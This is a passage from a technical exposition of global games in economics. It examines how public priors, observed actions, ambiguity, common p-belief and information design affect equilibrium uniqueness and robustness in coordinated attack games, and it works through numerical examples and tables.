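So far the players have had nothing in common to go on. Suppose instead that they share a prior under which θ is normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation τ. The mean could be a published forecast. A player who sees x now estimates θ as a weighted average,

(σ²y + τ²x)/(σ² + τ²),

which is closer to y when the signal is noisier. Consider an equilibrium in which players attack if this estimate is above a cutoff κ.

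A player whose estimate is exactly κ must have received the signal κ + (σ²/τ²)(κ − y). This player expects the others' signals to lie around κ, with variance (2σ²τ² + σ⁴)/(σ² + τ²). Dividing the gap between the player's own signal and κ by the standard deviation gives the share of others who are expected to have lower signals and stay out. It is Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where

γ = (σ²/τ⁴)(σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

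The player is indifferent if the estimate equals this share:

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

With a completely vague prior, γ is zero and the cutoff is 1/2, as before. In general, the right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in κ, and its slope is at most 0.399√γ. If γ is at most 6.283, the slope never exceeds 1, so the equation has one solution for every y. Morris and Shin show that only the corresponding strategy then survives deletion. If γ is larger, the equation has several solutions for some values of y.

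If y = 1/2 and γ = 10, which holds when σ and τ are both about 0.26, the equation has three solutions, near 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89. The greatest equilibrium has the lowest cutoff, 0.11, because players then attack most often. Averaged over all states, about 98% of them attack. The least equilibrium has the cutoff 0.89, and about 2% attack on average. The equilibrium near 0.50 is unstable because a player's best reply to a cutoff slightly above it is an even higher cutoff.

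Dominance regions therefore do not guarantee a unique equilibrium. In this example, each has a probability of about 2.6%. Deletion begins at both ends but stops at 0.89 from above and 0.11 from below, and players with estimates in between could rationally attack or not attack.

Multiple equilibria can persist because players with low or high estimates don't expect to rank in the middle. Under a vague prior, a player at the cutoff always does. When everyone knows that the prior mean is 0.5, a player with an estimate of 0.11 suspects that it is too low and expects 89% of the others to be more optimistic. If those players attack, there is just enough support to make up for the poor conditions. A player with an estimate of 0.89 expects to be among the most optimistic, so staying out is as reasonable as attacking if the others also use a cutoff of 0.89.

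More precise private signals reverse this. If σ falls from 0.26 to 0.21 and τ stays the same, γ drops below 6.283 and 0.50 is the only cutoff. The more precise the prior, the harder this is to achieve:

| Prior standard deviation τ | Largest σ that guarantees one equilibrium at every y | σ as a multiple of τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.34 |
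| 0.05 | 0.0088 | 0.18 |

Private signals can be much noisier than the prior and still leave only one equilibrium if the prior is vague, but they must be several times as accurate as the prior if it is precise. Morris and Shin derive a similar condition for other payoffs, and it is stricter when the gain depends strongly on f and only weakly on θ.

Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, studies what happens when public and private errors both vanish. If the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private one, the game has several equilibria, which approach those of the game in which θ is common knowledge. For example, if the private variance falls by a factor of 100, the public one must fall by more than a factor of 10. Hellwig's working paper *Public Information, Private Information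 and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* presents this as a criticism of Morris and Shin's 1998 result, which relied on players having only private signals. A model that approaches common knowledge can have one equilibrium or several, depending on how quickly each kind of error disappears.

### Why a bad forecast makes players cautious

Even when there is only one equilibrium, shared information can affect behaviour far more than it affects players' estimates of θ. If τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.02, players give the prior mean a weight of only 4% when they estimate θ, yet a prior mean of 1/3 raises the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.70.

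The player at this cutoff has a signal of about 0.715 and, because of the poor forecast, an estimate of 0.70. The player's uncertainty about another player's signal has a standard deviation of only about twice this small difference, so the player thinks 70% of the others have received worse signals and will stay out. Morris and Shin discuss this effect for errors that shrink together with σ² = τ⁴. They give the cutoff as 0.7 for a mean of 1/3, but their formula yields about 0.57. The value 0.70 requires σ² = 4τ⁴, as in the example here.

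A fall in a player's private signal can cancel out a better forecast. With the same σ and τ, a mean of 1/2 and a player who is just indifferent, a fall of 0.0004 in the signal would offset a rise of 0.01 in the mean if only the estimate of θ mattered. Because the player also expects others to respond to the forecast, the signal has to fall by about 0.014, which is 35 times as much. Morris and Shin suggest this is one reason financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little news. They also cite Michael Chwe's finding that advertisers of products people want to use together pay a premium for very large television audiences.

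The mean has an even greater effect when γ is above 6.283. At γ = 10, there are several equilibria only when y is between about 0.46 and 0.54. The single cutoff is 0.96 when y is 0.4 and 0.04 when y is 0.6, so a modest rise in y takes the population from almost never attacking to almost always attacking.

### When players can see what others do

Depositors can see the queue outside a bank, and protesters can see the size of a crowd. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, study an attack that succeeds if f exceeds θ, which now measures the strength of the bank or government. If players have a flat prior and private signals of θ alone, there is one equilibrium however precise the signals are. But if each player privately observes f − θ with a normal error, there are several equilibria when the error's standard deviation is below about 0.40 (a precision, or inverse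 variance, above 6.283).

The number is the same as in the γ condition because the mathematics is similar. When more people attack, everyone's signal rises, so more people want to attack. If the signals are precise enough, this second increase can be larger than the first, so the same θ is consistent with both a small attack and a large one.

*Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019) gives a simpler case in which players observe f with an error that is always smaller than one half. Suppose everyone attacks if θ is below some number t between 0 and 1, and nobody attacks otherwise. All players then observe a value above one half if everyone attacks and below one half if nobody does, so they can tell the two cases apart perfectly. Every t between 0 and 1 therefore gives an equilibrium.

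Players observe an attack before they take part in it. Grafenhofer and Kuhle interpret the equilibrium as a queue that has stopped changing before the bank opens, although people can still join or leave. If players instead see what others have irreversibly done, those actions are only further evidence about θ, and precise private evidence again leads to one equilibrium. Asset prices can also restore multiplicity. Grafenhofer and Kuhle note that Andrew Atkeson, and George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning, had argued that prices collect private information and make it public, so more precise private signals can produce several equilibria.

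### Signals of unknown quality

The γ condition assumes that players know how accurate their signals are. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) drops this assumption and has players judge each action by its worst possible expected payoff.

In his opening example, a good and a bad state are equally likely. Investing pays 2 if the state is good and more than two thirds of the players invest, and −1 otherwise. Each player receives a signal that is correct with a probability between one half and 1, but nobody knows the exact value. A player with bad news fears that the signal is perfectly accurate and stays out. A player with good news fears that it is worthless, in which case half the others have bad news and stay out, so the investment fails. The only equilibrium is therefore that nobody invests. If the players knew that the signals were worthless, there would also be an equilibrium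 in which everyone invests.

The same thing happens in the model with gain θ + f − 1. With a prior mean of 0.4, a prior precision of 2 and a known signal precision of 0.1, there are three equilibria. If players think the signal precision could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1, only one is left, and its cutoff is very high. Ui concludes that news of doubtful quality makes currency attacks less likely but makes lenders more likely to refuse to renew a loan, since refusing is their safe choice.

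This result depends on the safe action paying a constant amount, which even a pessimistic player can count on. In the basic attack game, the safe action pays M(1 − f) in the unfavourable state, so a pessimistic player would fear a bad outcome from either action, and the result doesn't apply directly.

### A regime that fights back

*Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) adds a large investor who wants to protect a currency. The investor has a private signal of the currency's strength and can pay to offset part of the attack. Traders choose at the same time as the investor, so they cannot see what the investor does. Paying is worthwhile only when the currency's strength is intermediate, because a very weak currency falls anyway and a very strong one needs no help.

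The currency model has one equilibrium with a cutoff when there is no investor, but Lukyanov and Yosifov find a case with exactly three when the investor is included. In that case, the investor can offset an attack by 80% of the traders, and the prior is almost flat, so shared information plays no part. In the three equilibria, traders attack when their signal of the currency's strength is below −0.94, −0.56 and −0.41, respectively. The investor is active in the first two but not in the third.

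If traders expect a strong defence, they attack only on very bad signals. This widens the range of conditions in which the investor's help decides whether the currency survives, so the investor steps in more often, as the traders expected. If traders expect no defence, they attack more readily, which narrows this range and makes a defence no longer worth paying for.

The proof uses computer calculations with guaranteed error bounds. Three equilibria remain after small changes in the costs, the investor's capacity and the signal precisions. However, Lukyanov and Yosifov chose the numbers to produce this result, and traders attack only if they are 91.9% sure of success. The example shows that a hidden defence can create several equilibria, but it doesn't show that this is common.

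In *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025), a government and an opposition leader instead try to shift the signals that citizens receive. Citizens take these signals at face value, so there is no need to work out how much each side has distorted them. When neither side has the means to communicate, the model has a single pair of cutoffs, one for citizens' signals and one for the strength at which the government falls. When both do, only the opposition leader uses propaganda if the government is on the brink of collapse.

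### Does the answer depend on the assumed information?

Critics can object that global games only move the problem, because economists who no longer choose between equilibria still choose what the players know, and that choice can determine the outcome. In the example with γ = 10, a prior mean of 0.4 leads to almost no attacks and a mean of 0.6 to almost constant ones. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz made the general point in 2007. As Lukyanov and Yosifov summarise it, predictions that narrow down the possible outcomes are usually sensitive to small changes in what players believe about each other's beliefs.

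In a game with two actions and the same payoffs for everyone, many details of the information don't matter. When errors are small, players choose the Laplacian action whatever the distribution of the errors and whatever the smooth prior, even if some players have much more precise signals than others. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that with any number of players and actions, each player still has only one strategy left as the errors vanish. But in these more general games, that strategy may depend on the exact distribution of the errors. Morris and Shin mention a currency model with one large trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on whose information is better.

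Another reply is that the signals are only a convenient way of describing beliefs. Following work by Morris, Shin and Yildiz, Balbus and colleagues show that, with or without a common prior, the argument needs players to be nearly certain that almost everyone considers their own optimism about average, and so on at every level. This makes the assumption clearer but does not remove it, and the player with an estimate of 0.11 in the example above does not satisfy it.

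A third reply is that players don't have to go through the whole chain of reasoning at once. In *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025), players choose again in every period, and their gain depends on θ and on how many attacked in the previous period, so each period works like one round of deleting strategies. As players learn more about θ, they end up playing the risk-dominant action if and only if the precision of their beliefs grows more slowly than the square of time.

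If players receive one equally good signal per period, precision grows in proportion to time, and the starting point doesn't matter. Precision grows much faster if they meet at random and pool everything they know, and an early burst of attacks can then sustain itself. In the table of deletion rounds, each round moves the boundary by a distance proportional to the current error. If errors shrink too quickly, the boundary stops before it reaches 1/2, which may explain the difference.

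Researchers who use global games to interpret data rely on a unique equilibrium, because each set of conditions then predicts one pattern of outcomes. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses this property to turn the model into a statistical model of coups, with separate measures of how much citizens want to overthrow a government and how feasible it is. If citizens share precise public information or can watch each other gather, the same conditions could lead to either a coup or calm, and researchers might mistake a difference in expectations for a difference in the government's strength.

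## What does the common prior itself contribute?

"Always attack" and "never attack" are equilibria of the basic game with or without a common prior. A common prior limits how often players can believe that the state is favourable, and how far a rare doubt about other players can spread through the population. The limit on doubt lets economists work out which extreme survives small changes to the game. In the favourable state, "nobody attacks" survives if L exceeds M and "everyone attacks" survives if M exceeds L, but neither survives without a common prior.

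### Beliefs have to average to the prior

Under a common prior, the players' posterior beliefs average to π. In the three-signal example, π is one half. Across both states, 25% of signals are bad, 30% are middling and 45% are good, so the average belief is 0.25 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.45 × 8/9 = 0.5. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, build this into their definition of an information structure as a probability distribution over the state and the players' beliefs that gives each state its prior probability.

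A player therefore holds a belief of q or higher in the favourable state with probability at most π/q. Suppose attackers lose an additional c in the unfavourable state, with M = 1 and c = 0.25. Nobody with a belief below c/(M + c) = 0.2 attacks, even if everyone else attacks. If π is 0.05, then on average at most 0.05/0.2 = 25% of the players attack, whatever their signals and whichever equilibrium they play. This limit doesn't apply to players with different priors, because they could all be confident of the favourable state all the time. In the basic game c is zero, so the limit has no effect.

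### Almost common knowledge

To see how doubt spreads, we need a weaker version of common knowledge, such as the one Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed in 1989. Players p-believe an event if each of them assigns it a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if they p-believe it, p-believe that they all p-believe it, and so on without end.

Establishing common p-belief doesn't require checking infinitely many levels of belief. Monderer and Samet call an event p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. They prove that something is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event has happened that leads everyone to p-believe it. For example, suppose General A sends B a messenger with the news that the enemy is weak, and the messenger gets through nine times in ten. If he arrives, B is certain of both the news and the arrival, and A is 90% sure that he has arrived.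 The arrival is therefore 0.9-evident, so a single delivery makes it common 0.9-belief that the enemy is weak.

In the electronic mail game, the computers confirm each message they receive until one is lost, and a player whose last message goes unanswered thinks the other probably never received it. With π = 1/2 and a 10% chance of losing each message, the players therefore never have common p-belief that the state is favourable for any p of one half or more, even though the computers send ten messages on average when the state is favourable.

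A large finite number of levels of near-certainty is not a good substitute for common knowledge. In the two-player investment game of Morris and Shin, suppose both players see a signal of 0.4 and the signal errors have a standard deviation of 0.006. Both are at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that both are this sure, and so on for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, both could rationally invest. But in the only equilibrium neither does, because 0.4 is below the cutoff of one half. It is never common p-belief here, for any p above one half, that θ exceeds a given number, because a player with the lowest signal consistent with such a belief would think the other's signal is as likely to be below that level as above it.

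### How far can doubt spread?

An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least p to all the others playing theirs. In the favourable state, if a player expects the others either all to stay out or all to attack, staying out is a best reply when the probability that they all stay out is at least M/(M + L). With M = 1 and L = 2, "nobody attacks" is therefore 1/3-dominant and "everyone attacks" is 2/3-dominant.

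If the payoffs of a game are common p-belief, players can play any p-dominant equilibrium of that game. The proof uses a restricted game in which players must play their parts whenever they p-believe that the payoffs are common p-belief, and can choose freely otherwise. This game has an equilibrium. Players under the restriction believe with probability at least p that all the others are under it too, so by p-dominance they would play their parts even without it.

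The question is then how often the payoffs are common p-belief. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, answer it for players who share a prior. They let each player require a different probability. Suppose the payoffs are as described, and each player knows his own, with probability 1 − ε. If the required probabilities add up to less than 1, then this is common p-belief with a probability of at least

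1 − ε(1 − smallest requirement)/(1 − sum of requirements).

For two players who each require a belief of at least 1/3, the fraction is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. An event with a probability of 99% is then common 1/3-belief with a probability of at least 98%.

The factor of 2 comes from summing a geometric series. Suppose that, with probability ε, something odd happens that makes player 1 attack regardless. Player 2 joins only if he thinks player 1 is at least two thirds likely to be attacking. So whenever player 2 attacks by mistake, the odd case must be at least twice as likely as the normal one, which means he can attack by mistake in normal cases with probability at most ε/2. Those mistakes can in turn lead player 1 to attack by mistake in further cases with probability at most ε/4, and so on. The total is at most ε(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2ε.

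This calculation needs a common prior because it compares different players' doubts on one scale. It also needs the sum of the requirements to be strictly below 1. Morris and Shin's survey gives the condition as "at most 1", but Kajii and Morris show that at a sum of exactly 1, an event can be almost certain and still never be common p-belief. With three players who each require 1/3, one player's doubt can spread to two others, each half as often, so the total probability of doubt does not shrink from one step to the next.

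With n players, this method requires L to be more than n − 1 times M, so for M = 1 and L = 2 it already fails at three players. A hundred players would need a loss more than 99 times the gain, and a continuum never satisfies the requirement. Kajii and Morris note that their condition becomes more severe as the number of players grows.

The p-dominance condition is stricter than the attack game requires because it allows for the worst case, in which the other players all attack whenever they do not all stay out. With a hundred players, one stray attacker barely changes f, and a player who expects a few such attackers still prefers to stay out.

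### What robustness means

Kajii and Morris call an equilibrium robust if every game close enough to the original has an equilibrium in which the players almost always take the original actions. In a close game, with probability 1 − ε for some small ε, all players have the original payoffs and know their own. In the remaining cases, payoffs can be anything.

An equilibrium can exist without being robust. "Always attack" is an equilibrium of the basic game whatever the players learn about the state, as long as the payoffs always match the table. A test of robustness also allows rare cases in which the payoffs differ. The following construction, adapted to the attack game from Oyama's (2023) lecture slides, *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, shows how such cases can eliminate this equilibrium.

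Suppose there are three players in the favourable state, with M = 1 and L = 2. Nature chooses m by counting up from 0 and stopping at each number with probability 1%. It then randomly assigns the numbers m + 1, m + 2 and m + 3 to the players, one each. Each player sees only their own number. Players with a 1 or a 2 prefer to stay out whatever the others do, and everyone else has the usual payoffs. All three players have the usual payoffs about 98% of the time.

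A player with the number 3 is almost equally likely to be first, second or third in the order:

- If third, the others have 1 and 2, and both stay out.
- If second, the others have 2 and 4, and one stays out.
- If first, the others have 4 and 5, and both may attack.

At best this player expects about half of the others to attack, so the expected gain from attacking is about 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, and players with a 3 do not attack. The same argument then applies to players with a 4, a 5 and every higher number, so nobody attacks. If M exceeded L, a few players who always attacked could rule out the equilibrium in which nobody attacks by the same reasoning.

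The construction works because the payoffs, however likely, are not common 2/3-belief. In *Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs*, Kajii and Morris (1997) explain that every strict equilibrium survives small changes that leave the payoffs approximately common knowledge. They add in their earlier paper that all strict equilibria would be robust if players' signals about payoffs had to be independent, or if the number of possible situations were bounded. Therefore, only long chains of linked signals can rule out universal attack in the favourable state.

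### A test that works for large groups

Many-player games with two actions and the same payoffs for everyone have a potential function. This is a single function of everyone's actions that rises or falls by exactly a player's gain or loss whenever that player switches. If m of n players attack in the favourable state, and f counts only the other players, the potential is

v(m) = (M + L)m(m − 1)/(2(n − 1)) − Lm.

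When m others are already attacking, a player who joins them gains (M + L)m/(n − 1) − L, and the potential v changes by the same amount. The potential is 0 if nobody attacks and n(M − L)/2 if everyone does. It is convex in the number of attackers, so it is highest when either nobody or everyone attacks.

Takashi Ui proved that an equilibrium is robust if it uniquely maximizes the potential. His result uses a slightly weaker kind of robustness, in which players with unusual payoffs always have a dominant action. Morris and Shin point out that this makes it robust for everyone to play the Laplacian action. The potential when everyone attacks, divided by n, is (M − L)/2, which is the average gain from attacking when every f is equally likely. So "everyone attacks" is robust if M exceeds L, and "nobody attacks" is robust if L exceeds M.

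Oyama's slides also give a formula for the largest effect the rare cases can have. If the probability that some player has unusual payoffs is ε, there is an equilibrium in which the probability that anyone attacks is at most a fixed multiple of ε. The table gives this multiple for M = 1 and L = 2, next to the sum used in the p-dominance test.

| Number of players | Sum of required probabilities | Does the p-dominance test work? | Multiple of ε from the potential |
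|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.3 | No | 2 |
| 100 | 33 | No | 9.5 |

With a hundred players and a one-in-a-thousand chance that at least one of them has unusual payoffs, the probability that nobody attacks in that equilibrium is at least 99%. For much larger groups, the multiple grows by about one for every twelve players, so the guarantee becomes weak. The assumption behind it also becomes less plausible, since a crowd of a million people almost certainly includes someone with unusual payoffs. These theorems cover finite groups, and for a continuum the more natural question is whether almost everyone stays out.

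### When is the test exact?

The potential test is sufficient for robustness. In *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) find a version that is also necessary for almost all payoffs in games with two actions and strategic complementarity. It uses a "monotone potential", which must rise by at least a positive multiple of a player's gain when that player starts to attack, rather than match the gain exactly. The multiple can differ between players. For almost all payoffs, "nobody attacks" is robust if and only if some monotone potential is highest when nobody attacks. If there is none, Oyama and Takahashi construct signals under which an event is almost certain but the players never have the common belief in it that they would need.

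In an equivalent condition that is easier to picture, players join an attack one after another in a random order, and each expects only those earlier in the order to attack. If some way of choosing the order makes every player who might join willing to do so on average, "nobody attacks" is not robust. When all players have the same payoffs, a completely random order gives each an average gain of (M − L)/2.

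The monotone potential also applies to players with different payoffs. Dividing each player's gain by that player's own M + L leaves f minus the player's tipping fraction. If half of a large population has a tipping fraction of 0.4 in the favourable state and the other half has 0.7, the average is 0.55. This is above one half, so "nobody attacks" is robust. If the whole population had a tipping fraction of 0.4, "everyone attacks" would be robust.

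Oyama and Takahashi (2024) extend the equivalence to all payoffs for the two extreme outcomes. This settles the borderline case where M equals L. In that case, both extremes have a potential of zero in the favourable state, and neither is robust.

### What if the players already have signals?

These results start from a game in which everyone knows the payoffs, and then add a little uncertainty. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) instead starts from a game in which players are already uncertain about the state, as they are in the attack game. An analyst knows roughly what players believe about the state and about each other, but not whether they also share signals that carry no information about the state. An outcome is robust if every nearby game, with or without such signals, has an outcome close to it.

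They prove that if a game with strategic complementarities has a potential in each state, and a unique Bayesian equilibrium maximizes expected potential, then that equilibrium is robust. One of their examples is a two-player global game without dominance regions, where the players always choose the risk-dominant action in the robust equilibrium, as they would in a standard global game.

The attack game satisfies these conditions for a finite number of players. In a large population, the potential per player is approximately (M + L)f²/2 − Lf in the favourable state and −(M + L)(f − f²/2) in the unfavourable one. If L exceeds M, both are highest at f = 0, so "never attack" is robust whatever signals the players receive.

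If M exceeds L, a threshold equilibrium can be the robust one. Take the three-signal example with M = 3 and L = 1:

| Strategy | f if favourable | f if unfavourable | Expected potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack only on a good signal | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Attack on a middling or good signal | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Always attack | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

"Attack only on a good signal" has the highest expected potential and is an equilibrium, since players with a good signal expect to gain about 1.56 by attacking and those with a middling signal expect to lose about 1.67. "Never attack" and "always attack" are also equilibria. Robustness is therefore a reason to expect a threshold equilibrium even when both of these exist, but only if the loss from a failed attack is smaller than the gain from a successful one.

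### What happens without a common prior?

If the players have different priors, doubts can spread without shrinking. Kajii and Morris use a chain of situations to show that their result then fails, and the same chain applies to the attack game. Suppose there are 2,000 situations, and player 1 thinks the odd-numbered ones have a total probability of 70%, while player 2 thinks the even-numbered ones do. Each player considers all the odd-numbered situations equally likely, and all the even-numbered ones equally likely. Player 1 cannot tell situation 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. Player 2 recognises situation 1, but cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5, and so on.

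The payoffs are those of the favourable state with M = 1 and L = 2, except that in situation 1 player 2 attacks regardless. Neither player gives situation 1 a probability above 0.07%. In situations 1 and 2, player 1 thinks situation 1 is 70% likely, and so expects to gain at least 3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.1 by attacking. In situations 2 and 3, player 2 thinks situation 2, where player 1 attacks, is 70% likely, so player 2 attacks too. The same reasoning applies along the rest of the chain, so both players attack in all 2,000 situations. Under a common prior, if a situation like situation 1 had this probability, there would be an equilibrium in which an attack occurred at most 0.14% of the time.

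If player 2 instead stayed out regardless in situation 1, staying out would spread in the same way, so neither extreme is robust when players can have different priors. Oyama and Tercieux (2005) prove in *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors* that, for almost all payoffs, an equilibrium is robust to such disagreement if and only if each player has just one rationalizable action. This is true even if the players very probably know the payoffs, know that they all know them, and so on up to any finite level. None of the usual tests for robustness, including the potential test, is enough without a common prior.

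How much disagreement this takes depends on the payoffs. In the chain, each player must consider one kind of situation more than L/M times as likely as the other, and the players must disagree about which kind is more likely. With M = 1, the ratio must exceed 2 when L = 2 and 9 when L = 9. Oyama and Tercieux report a similar result for two-player games, in which a rare event can spread any strict equilibrium only if the players' priors are sufficiently different.

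The common prior restricts how often players hold certain beliefs more than it restricts the beliefs themselves. Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, a model with a common prior can reproduce any situation from a model with different priors, up to any finite level of beliefs about beliefs, although the situation may be very rare in the new model. Oyama and Tercieux conclude that assuming a common prior narrows predictions about what happens on average, but not predictions based on knowing what the players currently believe up to some finite level.

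### Rank beliefs and sentiment

Global games have a unique equilibrium under certain conditions, and most of these models assume a common prior. But Morris, Shin and Yildiz argue in *Common belief foundations of global games* that this uniqueness comes from players' beliefs about their rank, meaning how their view of the fundamentals compares with other players' views. If players are nearly certain of each other's rank beliefs, nearly certain that everyone is, and so on, each has only one rationalizable action.

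Balbus and colleagues adapt this to a continuum of players in the investment game, where the gain is θ + f − 1. Each player has an estimate x of θ, and a player's rank is the share of the population they expect to be no more optimistic than they are. If every member of a group puts their own rank within ε of one half and expects at least 1 − ε of the population to belong to the group, then members with x above 1/2 + 2ε attack and those with x below 1/2 − 2ε stay out. With ε = 0.05, these limits are 0.6 and 0.4.

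The proof starts with the most optimistic member who could still rationally stay out. This member must expect at least a share x of the population to stay out. The members who could stay out are no more optimistic, so they make up at most 1/2 + ε of the population, and players outside the group add at most ε. Hence x is at most 1/2 + 2ε, and any member above that limit attacks. The argument does not require a common prior.

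The proposition as printed has a gap. It requires the group's beliefs to form a closed set in a compact space, and such a set contains a most optimistic member. At least 1 − ε of the population would be no more optimistic than this member, who would therefore rank near the top instead of the middle. For ε below one quarter no such group exists, and for larger ε the result covers only players who have a dominant action anyway. The reasoning works if optimism within the group has no upper or lower limit, as under the flat prior of the standard global game. Dominance regions then ensure that some player is the most optimistic of those who could still stay out.

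A common prior limits rank beliefs just as it limits beliefs about the state. If no two players are equally optimistic, their true ranks average one half in any population, so under a common prior their expected ranks must also average one half. Some players may think that most others are more optimistic than they are, but it is impossible for all players to think so on every occasion.

Without a common prior, players can all expect more than half of the others to be more optimistic than they are. Balbus and colleagues mention a global game without a common prior that Sergei Izmalkov and Muhamet Yildiz used in 2010 to study investor sentiment, meaning how likely players think it is that others are more optimistic than they are. Suppose every player, whatever their signal, expects a share q of the others to be more optimistic. A player at the cutoff then expects f to equal q, so the cutoff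 is 1 − q instead of one half. In the attack game with M = 1 and L = 2, the favourable state corresponds to θ = 1/3. If dominance regions are added at both ends and signals are very precise, players attack in that state when q is above two thirds, the tipping fraction. A common prior would have kept q at one half.

### Should a model assume a common prior?

Kojevnikov and Song (2026) summarise the debate over the common prior assumption in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*. In its favour, they say that it makes models easier to solve and underlies several basic results of economic theory, including Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. This means that if their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Critics such as Eddie Dekel and Faruk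 Gul reply that a common prior is neither a plausible nor a meaningful description of what players believe about each other.

Even small disagreements can rule out a common prior. In an example by Kojevnikov and Song, each of two players has a number as their type and believes the other's number equals a fixed fraction of their own plus a normally distributed error. Their beliefs can come from a common prior only if both assume exactly the same variance for the error.

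Economists have also used the common prior to prove that equilibria exist. Kojevnikov and Song show that for finitely many players a weaker condition is enough in a wide class of games. It requires a single probability distribution, with independent types, that gives positive probability to every event any player considers possible. This condition always holds if there are only countably many types, but fails if all players see the same signal from a continuous range. The attack game doesn't need even this condition, because of its strategic complementarity.

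The best argument for assuming a common prior may be that it limits what an economist can explain by disagreement alone. An economist who can give each player a different prior can explain almost any attack, or the absence of one, by choosing a suitable pattern of disagreement. But players need some reason to have the same prior, and the most obvious one is shared experience. Traders who have seen many currency crises may have similar views of how often attacks succeed and how well others judge conditions. Depositors facing the first run on their bank have much less experience to draw on.

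## Can chosen information or a shared random signal decide the outcome?

An organiser who controls what the players learn can guarantee an attack only if some player, after some signal, would attack alone. In the basic game no player would, so "never attack" remains an equilibrium whatever information the organiser chooses. A random signal that everyone sees can switch the population between everyone attacking and no one attacking, but it doesn't rule out either outcome.

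### Why information alone is not enough

In information design, an organiser, such as a central bank or the leader of an uprising, commits in advance to a rule that determines which signals the players receive in each state. The players know the rule and use it to interpret their signals. The organiser cannot pay or force anyone.

If the organiser of the basic game could also choose the equilibrium, they could reveal nothing and have everyone play "always attack". But a lone attacker loses at least L after every signal, so "never attack" remains an equilibrium, and an organiser who must expect the least equilibrium cannot rely on "always attack".

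Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, prove a general version for finitely many players. The organiser can guarantee a positive probability that everyone attacks only if the players can be ordered so that the first would attack alone in some state, the second would attack in some state if the first did, and so on. No such order exists in the basic game, because no player would attack alone in any state.

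The kind of signals the organiser needs also depends on which equilibrium they expect the players to choose. *What it is to Obey* (2026) proves that, in games of incomplete information, recommending an action to each player is always enough if and only if the organiser assumes that the players will choose the organiser's preferred equilibrium. Otherwise, the signals may need to carry more than a recommendation.

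### Adding a very favourable state

Suppose there is a third state, with probability δ, in which a player who attacks gains k whatever the others do, for example because the enemy has already fled. The favourable state has probability π as before, and the unfavourable state has probability 1 − π − δ.

The organiser publicly announces "go" whenever the state is very favourable, and also in some cases where it is only favourable. Write m for the total probability of those extra cases. A player who hears "go" and expects nobody else to attack has an expected gain from attacking of

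(δk − mL)/(δ + m).

If δk exceeds mL, attacking alone is worthwhile, so everyone attacks. If δk is smaller than mL, "nobody attacks" is still an equilibrium after the announcement.

With M = 1, L = 2, k = 1 and δ = 0.1, m can be anything below 0.05, provided π is at least that large. The guaranteed probability of an attack therefore approaches 0.15. The organiser does better by adding favourable cases than unfavourable ones, because attacking alone is worse than the safe option by 2 in a favourable case and by 3 in an unfavourable one.

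### Why private signals achieve more

A public announcement must convince players to attack even if they expect to attack alone. With private signals, the organiser needs to convince only a few players to do this, and the others can then follow.

Suppose the organiser wants an attack with probability 0.25, so m = 0.15. A public "go" would not be enough, since a lone attacker would expect a payoff of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8. The organiser therefore also draws a score between 0 and 1. Some of the very favourable cases, with total probability 0.01, get scores above 0.96. The other "go" cases get scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.96. Each player sees the score with an independent error, drawn uniformly from between −0.02 and 0.02.

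Players who see a number above 0.98 know that the state is very favourable, so they attack whatever the others do. Now take a player who sees a number below 0.94. For this player the chance of the very favourable state is 0.09/0.24, or 37.5%. If everyone who sees a higher number attacks, the player considers every f equally likely, or expects an even larger f near the bottom of the scale. The expected gain from attacking is then at least

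0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × (3 × 0.5 − 2) = 0.0625.

Players with numbers between 0.94 and 0.98 gain more. Attacking therefore spreads from the highest numbers to the lowest, and everyone who hears "go" attacks.

This adapts a construction from *Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) to a continuum of players. The score only puts the players in a random order, in which each expects about half of the others to come earlier. It has no effect on payoffs beyond what it reveals about the state.

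In the favourable state, a player who expects half of the others to attack loses (L − M)/2 by attacking. The organiser can make the part with the highest scores as small as desired, so the requirement approaches

δk > m(L − M)/2.

In the example, m can now be anything below 0.2, and the guaranteed probability of an attack approaches 0.30. The table shows how the two limits depend on L, with M = 1, k = 1, δ = 0.1 and enough prior probability on the favourable state.

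| L | Limit with a public announcement | Limit with private signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

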